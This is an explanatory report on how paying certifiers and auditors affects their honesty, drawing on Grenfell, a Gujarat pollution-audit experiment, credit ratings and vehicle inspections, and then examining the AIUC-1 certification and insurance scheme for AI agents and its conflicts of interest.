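Only a well-known certifier could have done this much damage. Arconic needed the BBA's name to sell to housing projects, and Jones would probably not have copied test results from a body he had never heard of. Once the certificates existed, people stopped doing checks they might otherwise have done. Jones did not read the test reports, LABC expected councils not to repeat his work, and Kingspan itself stopped testing.

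Suppose 60 of every 100 products are safe and a careless certifier passes all 100, so a certified product has a 60% chance of being safe. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who believes the certifier passes 90% of safe products and only 5% of unsafe ones will put that chance at 96% and see little reason to investigate. A buyer who has never heard of the certifier will stay at 60% and ask for the test reports.

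Some designers might not have checked in any case. Roper thought that many didn't understand the rules, and the Inquiry held that any competent professional should have read the whole Reynobond certificate and not relied on its Class 0 claim alone. But others could have discovered the lack of evidence for K15 by asking for it, as Wintech and NHBC did.

### Who should issue certificates now

The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would assess products and issue certificates. The government agreed in February 2025 to create the regulator but refused to let it certify products, saying this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator" (Fire Protection Association's *Government gives response to Grenfell Inquiry recommendations*). The same body would have both tested products and judged whether the tests were good enough. Ministers also doubted that one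 organisation could handle all the work, according to Riding's *5 things we learned from the construction products green paper*.

Private certifiers would therefore continue to certify products under the proposals Riding describes. The regulator would audit them, set minimum requirements such as how often they must test samples, and check some products on the market.

The government's objection is partly right, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would have a reason not to expose it. But the government's solution still has manufacturers paying the bodies that certify their products. Energy Star also kept private certifiers, but it reduced this conflict of interest by having the EPA decide whether to disqualify products that failed. The British regulator will need a similar power over individual certificates for its audits to protect people from bad ones.

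Reform has been slow. The government began consulting on its plans for the regulator in December 2025 (Tulloch, 2026, *Key Takeaways From The Third Grenfell Progress Report*) and published a white paper in February 2026. According to *Construction Products Reform* (Tulloch and Blest, 2026), only about 37% of construction products fall under the current regulations, and people often wrongly take the existing product marks as a sign of safety. The white paper would require manufacturers to assess the safety risks of products outside the current regulations before selling them.

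The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government expected secondary legislation later in 2026 and the remaining changes when Parliament had time (*Government cracks down on unsafe and unregulated building products*). In July 2026 the Glass and Glazing Federation was still telling its members to prepare (*GGF encourages businesses to prepare for the next phase of construction product reform*).

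Mondaq's *Construction Products Reform White Paper Published* describes a proposal to require manufacturers to tell certification schemes when they have carried out tests and share information about them. Arconic's contract with the BBA already required this, but Arconic ignored the requirement for a decade without losing its certificate. A legal duty will work better only if somebody suspends certificates when manufacturers don't provide this information.

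## Experiments and field studies on auditors paid by those they audit

TRUSTe and the BBA both depended on fees from the companies they judged, and both certified some they should have refused. That doesn't prove the fees were to blame, because the BBA also lacked fire expertise and TRUSTe had a small staff. There is better evidence from markets where the way auditors were chosen or paid changed while little else did. The best comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the pollution regulator let four economists change the audit rules for about half of a group of factories.

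### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. Under the scheme's safeguards, the regulator was to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

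Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. This gap suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

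The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a modest profit.
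3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

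### How often a passing report was true

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checkers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checkers found only 19% in that range. The back-checkers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. Auditors who were only hiding violations would have reported those clean readings correctly, so many seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

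The table covers all air and water pollutants together. The figures combine the average for factories under the old rules with the researchers' estimates of how the other groups differed.

| | Readings within the limit, by back-check | Readings within the limit, by auditor | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 56% | 85% | 29% |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 5% |

If auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, about 66% of passing readings were correct under the old rules and about 92% under the new rules. The regulator would have been right 56% of the time by assuming that every reading was within the limit, so the old audits gave it very little information. As in the certification formula, nearly all of the gain under the new rules came from passing fewer violations.

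Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year also reported more violations under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. It was only partial, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories, including those that had never filed an audit. Factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party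 audits to reduce pollution*.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules contributed a lot to it, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

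The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they were the ones that cleaned up. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

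### Which part of the package mattered

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package because 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each part contributed, or whether any would have worked alone.

Each part seems to need the others. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Back-checks do little if the factory still picks the auditor, because a lenient auditor will keep getting hired. Random assignment stops factories from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will still make up numbers.

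Two findings give limited evidence about individual parts of the new rules. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new rules and stayed flat under the old ones. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. There were also tentative signs that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a back-checker had visited one of their clients. Factories still paid these auditors, so the prospect of a check may have some effect by itself.

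### What India adopted

Gujarat changed its scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither factories nor officials can choose them, and factories pay a fixed price. Academic auditors also recheck the work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the experiment. 3ie says Gujarat adopted the scheme partly because the regulator was involved from the start and partly because everyone already agreed the old system was failing. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL says whether audits became more accurate across the state, so the scheme's adoption is not a replication of the experiment.

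In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules also list audits that the company itself assigns among an auditor's duties, and it is unclear how the two provisions fit together. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks or pay for accuracy. India has therefore clearly adopted only random assignment, one part of a package whose parts seem to depend on one another.

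If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's prevails. Two law students argue in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that this reduces audits to advice, and object that the rules don't require anyone to publish audit reports. They also suggest that regulators review a random subset of audits, which would restore something close to the back-checks.

### When Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers

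Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds for their ratings in 1970. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this four-year gap as a natural experiment.

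"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P caught up.

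The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with high expected fees or low credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. This is the strongest sign that the fees caused the rise, since a general change in S&P's methods should have affected other bonds too.

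The comparison shows that ratings depended on who paid, but not which ratings were more accurate. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh, because investors have interests of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' investment positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuers shop for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but argues that critics wrongly assume removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate.

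### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Certifiers also differ in how many rivals they have. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars' emission controls work and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers mainly want their cars to pass. A garage that fails a car risks losing years of repair work from its owner. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

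Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls, from an average of 93%. By their estimate, an extra rival lets through about one in 100 of the cars that should fail. That is a small effect, but three comparisons suggest it comes from cheating to keep customers:

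- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes. The rules made this trick easier with cars built before the 2001 model year, and rivals had almost no effect on pass rates for newer cars.
- New garages, which had few loyal customers, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did.

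Chile's government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each local market, and it added competitors in 13 markets through public tenders. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) followed more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old and compared the same vehicles and inspection companies before and after a rival arrived. The chance of passing at the existing company rose by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates started to rise two quarters before the rival opened, perhaps because companies wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

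Most of the damage came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and later rivals added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already faced competition. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many companies compete, and found almost no effect either, although other evidence showed inspectors cheating. A weak link between the number of rivals and the pass rate can therefore mean that nearly everyone is already lenient.

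The companies would have done better if both had stayed honest, because prices were fixed, the number of cars was the same either way, and cheating put their concessions at risk. But neither could rely on the other to refuse a bad car. Barahona and colleagues recommend one inspection company per market, chosen by tender, or several companies with drivers assigned to them. They found little sign that service got worse without competition, except that inspections took longer, which may only mean they were more thorough.

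Their estimate that a new rival raised local air pollution by about 20% is less certain. Fine particles come from many sources, and a California study they cite, by Sanders and Sandler, found that repairing cars after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality. The evidence on pass rates doesn't depend on this estimate.

Farhi and colleagues' worry that certifiers must please whoever picks them describes the market for emissions tests much better than Lizzeri's model, in which competition between certifiers can lead to fuller disclosure. Lizzeri's model fits markets where buyers notice and reward accuracy, but drivers don't want an accurate test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in who does the testing.

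### Whether ISO 9001 certificates track performance

Companies also pay for their own ISO 9001 certification, but researchers have studied the certified companies rather than the auditors. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the surviving adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. This is encouraging, but matching can't rule out that better-run companies were the ones that chose to apply.

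Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American factories for 11 years and also found faster growth after certification. Improvements in the factories' operations did not explain this growth, which was greater where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers. This fits Akerlof's account of why buyers want certificates. But the growth shows that buyers trusted the certificate, and certified factories would grow just as fast for a while if that trust were misplaced.

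### When reputation keeps a certifier strict

Defenders of issuer-pays reply that a certifier's business depends on its credibility. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies, sets out the argument that an agency relies so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that issuer-pays gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities sensibly, but they could still have rated all of them too high.

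A simple calculation shows when the argument should hold. Suppose a certifier has 1,000 clients that pay equal fees, and that it loses only the unsound client if it refuses one. If it would lose all 1,000 when exposed for passing that client, it should refuse whenever the chance of exposure is above one in 1,000. If it would lose only 20, the chance has to be above 5%. For an auditor with only five clients to lose, the chance has to be above 20%. These thresholds rise if refusals also put off other applicants.

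Reputation should therefore work best for large certifiers whose mistakes come to light quickly and whose relying parties can act on them. Certificate authorities come close to meeting these conditions. DigiNotar, for example, went bankrupt within weeks of its exposure. The BBA was well known, but for years few people could tell that its Reynobond certificate was wrong, and manufacturers had little reason to leave a certifier for being lenient.

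Where the audited company chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency can benefit an auditor more than one for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that Gujarat's more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, but false reports were still widespread in the market. They accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. They cite Griffin and Tang's study of one rating agency, where internal surveillance staff judged complex debt securities more accurately than staff closer to the business. The difference between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had more accurate information than the ratings it sold reflected.

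### Design features the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the Gujarat package as a whole. The researchers chose the factories at random, independent testers measured actual pollution, and false reports fell sharply. But this was one two-year trial in a state whose regulator already punished serious violations. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

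Of the individual measures, preventing companies from choosing who audits them has the widest support. Auditors in Gujarat were more truthful when factories couldn't pick them, inspectors in Chile became lenient once drivers could go elsewhere, and New York garages without outside customers ignored their rivals. The case for back-checks rests more on reasoning than on separate measurement, though it is hard to see how anyone could detect a false pass without one. Back-checks also require something a second tester can measure in the same way soon afterwards, which is easier with wastewater than with a company's security procedures. The only evidence for paying auditors for accuracy is the jump in the second year, and such pay can't work without back-checks to measure accuracy.

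Changing who pays auditors has weaker evidence behind it as a remedy on its own. S&P's ratings responded to a change in who paid, but investors can bias ratings too, and a higher fee without checks gives an auditor no reason to be honest. Energy Star recovered even though manufacturers pay its certifiers.

In the pollution study, honest audits led factories to clean up mainly where the regulator punished what the audits revealed. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear and changed little. If a scheme is meant to make sellers improve, as well as to tell buyers which ones are sound, those who rely on its certificates need to impose consequences even on sellers that narrowly fail.

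## AIUC-1 and other certificates for AI agents

A company buying an AI agent to answer its customers or pay its bills is in much the same position as Akerlof's buyer of used cars, because the seller knows roughly how often the agent invents an answer or leaks a file and the buyer doesn't. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 certificate in July 2025 to close that gap. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, describes it as the only published standard for agents with both independent certification and adversarial testing.

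### A startup selling standards, audits and insurance

*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) introduced AIUC's three founders on the day the company announced itself. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, had been the first product and sales hire at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business. Rajiv Dattani had led insurance work as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and then helped run METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

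They raised $15 million in a round led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. According to Kvist, Friedman had seen customers hesitate over GitHub's AI coding assistant because of intellectual-property risks, and had spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance startup to back. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested.

AIUC planned to write a standard, arrange audits against it and sell insurance to those who passed. Kvist expected vendors with safer agents to get better insurance terms, as drivers with airbags do, which would give vendors a financial reason to improve. He compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2 and to crash tests for cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies", he told Goldman. AIUC is independent of the companies that build the agents, but it earns money when they buy its certificates and insurance.

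### The 51 requirements

The fullest public statement of the standard is an attachment to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release of 15 July has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Examples | Tests by outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
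| Security | 10 | Detect hostile inputs, block unauthorised actions | Attacks on the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers | Harmful answers, off-topic answers, other high risks the vendor has identified |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers, restrict unsafe use of tools | Invented answers, use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, plan for failures, vet suppliers | None |
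| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons | None |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside experts to test the agent, at least every three months. For the rest, an auditor looks at evidence such as policies, software settings and logs. Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements, which depend on judgement. In the July release this is clearest in the society requirements, which let a vendor "implement or document" its guardrails.

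Some requirements are optional, including several about human control. A vendor can choose whether to flag risky outputs for human review and whether to let users pause or redirect the agent. Human approval before a sensitive action, such as a large refund, is a supplementary measure. Yet AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that bank staff should be able to pause an agent and should test that they can. The standard's suggestions for a vendor's failure plan include the ability for the vendor to freeze the system, but a buyer that wants its own way to stop the agent has to check that the vendor chose to provide one.

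The standard also requires the vendor to list the changes to its agent that need approval, such as switching to another AI model or removing a guardrail, and to name someone to approve each kind of change. That person works for the vendor, not for AIUC or the auditor.

### Invented answers: from requirement to evidence

Three of the requirements deal with hallucinations, which are answers that an AI system makes up. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might tell someone they have 90 days to get a refund when the shop allows only 30.

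Under the first requirement, D001, the vendor must have safeguards against this. One safeguard is a separate check that compares each draft answer with the shop's documents before the customer sees it. This check would stop the 90-day promise because the refund policy doesn't support it. According to Prediction Guard, which sells such a check, the standard calls for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" as evidence. The agent can also cite its sources or label uncertain answers.

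D002 requires outside experts to test for invented answers at least every three months. In this example, testers might ask the agent hundreds of questions about refunds, some of them worded to mislead it, and record each wrong answer. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a page on the reference site myctrl.tools, lists the requirement as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. The testers' report must include the risks they tested, their method and findings, and a timetable for fixes.

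E003 requires the vendor to have a written plan for when the safeguards fail and invented answers cost customers substantial sums. The plan must name the person in charge and set out how to tell customers and what immediate steps to take to limit the damage. It may also cover how to make an insurance claim.

None of the three sets a maximum error rate. An agent that invents one refund answer in 1,000 and an agent that invents one in 20 could both come with a complete report, whereas UL's household breakers had to pass a fixed numerical test. AIUC may apply its own threshold when it decides whether to certify, but the requirements don't state it. A single figure for all agents would make little sense, because an error about a drug matters more than an error about a jacket. In its advice on banks, AIUC suggested that a test report record the criteria for passing and that the bank decide whether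 the remaining risk is acceptable. Buyers of certified agents can make the same decision if they ask for the report.

### From scoping to renewal

Schellman, the American audit firm whose Terry O'Brien complained about template SOC 2 reports, was AIUC's first auditor. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) puts the whole process at four to eight weeks for most organisations. It runs as follows:

1. The vendor and its assessors settle which agents to examine, usually starting with those that have the most freedom to act or the most sensitive data.
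2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the requirements and identifies gaps.
3. AIUC helps the vendor to close them.
4. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and other difficult situations.
5. An outside audit firm reviews the evidence on the vendor's controls.
6. AIUC reviews the audit and test results and decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts 12 months.
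7. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the vendor goes through a full reassessment every year.

AIUC advises the vendor in the third step and tests the result in the fourth. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but AIUC does both. AIUC's advice may well make agents safer, and UL's engineers also commented on designs. But a failed test would partly reflect on that advice.

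A buyer also needs to know which agent was assessed. AIUC-1 had no definition of an AI agent when Zeltser wrote in April 2026, so the vendor decided what counted as one and which one to submit. By July AIUC had offered the Financial Stability Board a definition, along with a list of what an assessment should cover, including the model version, instructions, tools, data sources and permissions. Zeltser advises buyers to look for the same details, because a certificate that names only "the agent" probably won't cover what they use.

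According to Mindgard, AIUC hasn't published what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no stated deadline for repairs and no grace period, whereas Energy Star gives a manufacturer 20 days to respond. Mindgard infers that a failure puts the certificate at risk. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

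The requirements change every quarter too. The January 2026 revision altered dozens of them and added rules for agents that speak. Two certificates issued a few months apart may cover different requirements, so a buyer needs to check which version of the standard was used as well as which version of the agent was certified.

### Who has accepted it so far

Most of the evidence that the market accepts AIUC-1 comes from companies announcing their own success. Schellman (2026) issued a press release when it became the first auditor. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accountants, and UiPath, which makes office-automation software, each announced that their agents had passed. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced that AIUC had fully accredited it after watching it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) is a trade-press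 report of BlackLine's statement.

Two other signs come from established bodies. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that keeps a public registry of security assessments, now lists AIUC-1 certificates there, including one for Alpharun, a sales-coaching platform (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*). The AICPA, which is responsible for SOC 2, has joined AIUC in offering what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

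| 2026 | Event | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Schellman becomes the first auditor | Press release |
| February | ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, insures its agents | Interview with Kvist, trade press |
| 6 May | Fieldguide's agents are certified | Press release |
| June | Cloud Security Alliance lists AIUC-1 | Public registry |
| 19 October | AICPA and AIUC announce a joint offering | Trade press |
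| 4 November | Sensiba gains full accreditation | Press release |
| 18 November | BlackLine is certified | Trade press, from the company's statement |

Press releases are adequate evidence that these companies hold a certificate, since AIUC would object to a false claim, but poor evidence of what the certificate is worth. Each company also claims to be first in its own category: UiPath in enterprise automation, Fieldguide in audit and advisory software, and BlackLine in financial operations. They can make such claims only while few companies hold the certificate.

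Several of the companies and organisations also helped build the scheme. UiPath describes itself as a founding technical contributor to the standard, and Mindgard names ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice. AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the Cloud Security Alliance, which now lists it. Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so Fieldguide gains if more companies seek them. None of this is improper, and a new standard needs expert help, but early adoption by contributors is weaker evidence of credibility than adoption by companies that had no part in the scheme.

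The most important evidence would be a buyer that refuses to sign without the certificate, as banks do with SOC 2, but none of these announcements names one. Schellman says that companies increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose suppliers. This is plausible, but it does not show that they require AIUC-1. Mindgard reports that more than 100 security executives from large companies advised AIUC on the standard. Such executives could later demand the certificate from suppliers, but advising on the standard does not commit them to do so. Zeltser thought buyer demand was the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified, and added that a vendor without such demand could still use early certification to shape the conversation about security.

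### The charge that AIUC judges its own customers

The main criticism of AIUC-1 is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that builds on them. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Mike Kim, who runs an AI-governance consultancy, told Mindgard that buyers should understand before they commit that "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity".

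The main concern with AIUC's roles is that it takes fees from the vendors it judges and could gain an insurance customer by being lenient. Its other roles are less worrying. Writing a standard and certifying to it is common, and UL did both. An organization that both tests and certifies need not mislead anyone if its tests are strict.

The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Researchers found that this arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat and lenient inspections in Chile. Schellman says its independence keeps its findings objective, and it has a reputation to protect, but it also sells other certifications to the same clients. UiPath, for example, used Schellman for both AIUC-1 and an ISO certificate.

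AIUC supervises the auditors, which could be a safeguard. Sensiba's accreditation was provisional from the summer of 2026 until AIUC had watched it work. One observed audit shows what a firm can do when it knows someone is watching, but little about what it usually does. AIUC also decides whether an auditor is strict enough, even though AIUC grows as auditors bring in more clients. The national bodies that accredit ISO certifiers have no such stake in any one standard.

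The partnership with the AICPA might one day answer part of this criticism, if the AICPA took over supervising auditors. There was little sign of that by November, when Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body. The AICPA's difficulties with SOC 2 also suggest that it might be slow to catch bad auditors.

AIUC has described certification more cautiously to regulators than in publicity. It told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest in third-party assurance, though it didn't mention insurance. It also wrote that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that reliance on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". Two months earlier, in Fieldguide's press release, Dattani had said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises". Buyers should rely on what AIUC told the Board.

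### How much of a loss AIUC would bear

AIUC's founders answer the conflict-of-interest charge by pointing to its insurance business. They argue that AIUC would bear the losses directly if it certified dangerous agents, which gives it a reason to be strict that credit-rating agencies lacked. The insurers who founded UL had the same reason, because they paid for fire damage.

The reply is weaker for AIUC, which doesn't appear to pay the claims. Citing unnamed media reports, Mindgard says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for an insurer, which issues them and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of the insurers involved. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may also earn a contingent commission, a bonus that grows when claims are low. Mindgard is a vendor relaying other people's reporting, so its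 account is not conclusive, but it fits what AIUC said at launch. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC said that established insurers backed its policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million.

AIUC's commission rates aren't public, but invented ones show how the arrangement works. Suppose AIUC sells policies worth $10 million a year in premiums. It keeps 15% as commission, plus a bonus of 10% of whatever the insurer has left after commission and claims:

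| Claims in the year | AIUC's commission | AIUC's bonus | AIUC's income | Cost of the claims to AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $0.85 million | $2.35 million | – |
| $5 million | $1.5 million | $0.35 million | $1.85 million | $0.5 million |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | Nothing | $1.5 million | $0.85 million |

At these rates, AIUC bears 10% of a $5 million loss and less than 2% of a $50 million loss. It can lose its bonus but can't be made to pay out. The insurer bears nearly everything, and AIUC bears the smallest share of the largest losses, which matter most to the public.

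AIUC would also suffer later. An insurer that had paid claims because of several bad certificates could raise its prices or stop working with AIUC, and without an insurer AIUC would have no policies to sell. This is probably the strongest financial pressure on AIUC, but it depends on insurers tracing claims to weak certification and on AIUC not finding a replacement insurer.

Insurance puts no pressure on AIUC over agents that it certifies but doesn't insure. A vendor can buy the certificate alone, and ElevenLabs is the only policyholder that AIUC has publicized prominently. Its policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. Other kinds of harm may never lead to a claim.

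Insurers also gain more from measuring risk accurately than from certifying strictly. An insurer that knows an agent is risky can charge a higher premium and still make money. AIUC could therefore certify a weak agent, charge more to insure it and lose nothing, while buyers who saw only the certificate would not know about the higher premium. If AIUC published premiums, or at least each agent's risk band, buyers would know how risky insurers consider each agent.

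### Insurers as future relying parties

Insurers could eventually do for AIUC-1 what electrical inspectors did for UL's label. Many existing policies neither include nor exclude damage by AI agents, so insurers may be covering it without having charged for it. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American Insurance asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. If such limits spread, vendors will need separate cover, and whoever sells it can require a certificate.

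*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation. It advises insurers to consider which standards a customer's auditors have applied, and reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to encourage them to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. AIUC would benefit from this advice, and Trout works for AIUC, while Kvist and Dattani are among the co-authors. The other contributors include several academics and staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, though the paper states that contributing doesn't imply agreement with all of it.

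Trout and colleagues argue for relying on standards because the usual method of pricing insurance, which is based on past claims, won't work for AI agents. They write that the length of task agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims come from much weaker products. They propose using test results instead. That is reasonable if the tests predict losses, which nobody can yet show with so few claims.

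The same paper warns that an insurer of many certified agents might in effect be insuring the same risk many times. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause claims from a large number of agents at once, even if each had passed its own tests.

AIUC also has competitors in insurance. Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, sells AI liability policies under an arrangement with the Lloyd's of London insurance market (Lloyd's' *Armilla AI*). S&P Global describes another startup, Testudo, that wants to enter the same business early. Vendors who can insure their agents elsewhere need AIUC-1 less, unless these competitors start recognising it too.

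### ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI and an ethics label

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors examine policies, responsibilities and procedures, but don't try to make any particular agent misbehave. The certificate lasts three years, and each year auditors carry out a surveillance audit, about a third as long as the original, in which they read documents and meet the people in charge (Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*).

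ISO/IEC 42001 has better checks on certifiers than AIUC-1, which has better checks on the product. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can seek accreditation from a national body, and a separate standard sets out the competence and impartiality they need (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). Companies such as UiPath and Fieldguide hold both certificates, and Schellman and Zeltser regard them as complementary. A well-managed company can still release a bad agent, and a good agent can get worse if the company is badly managed.

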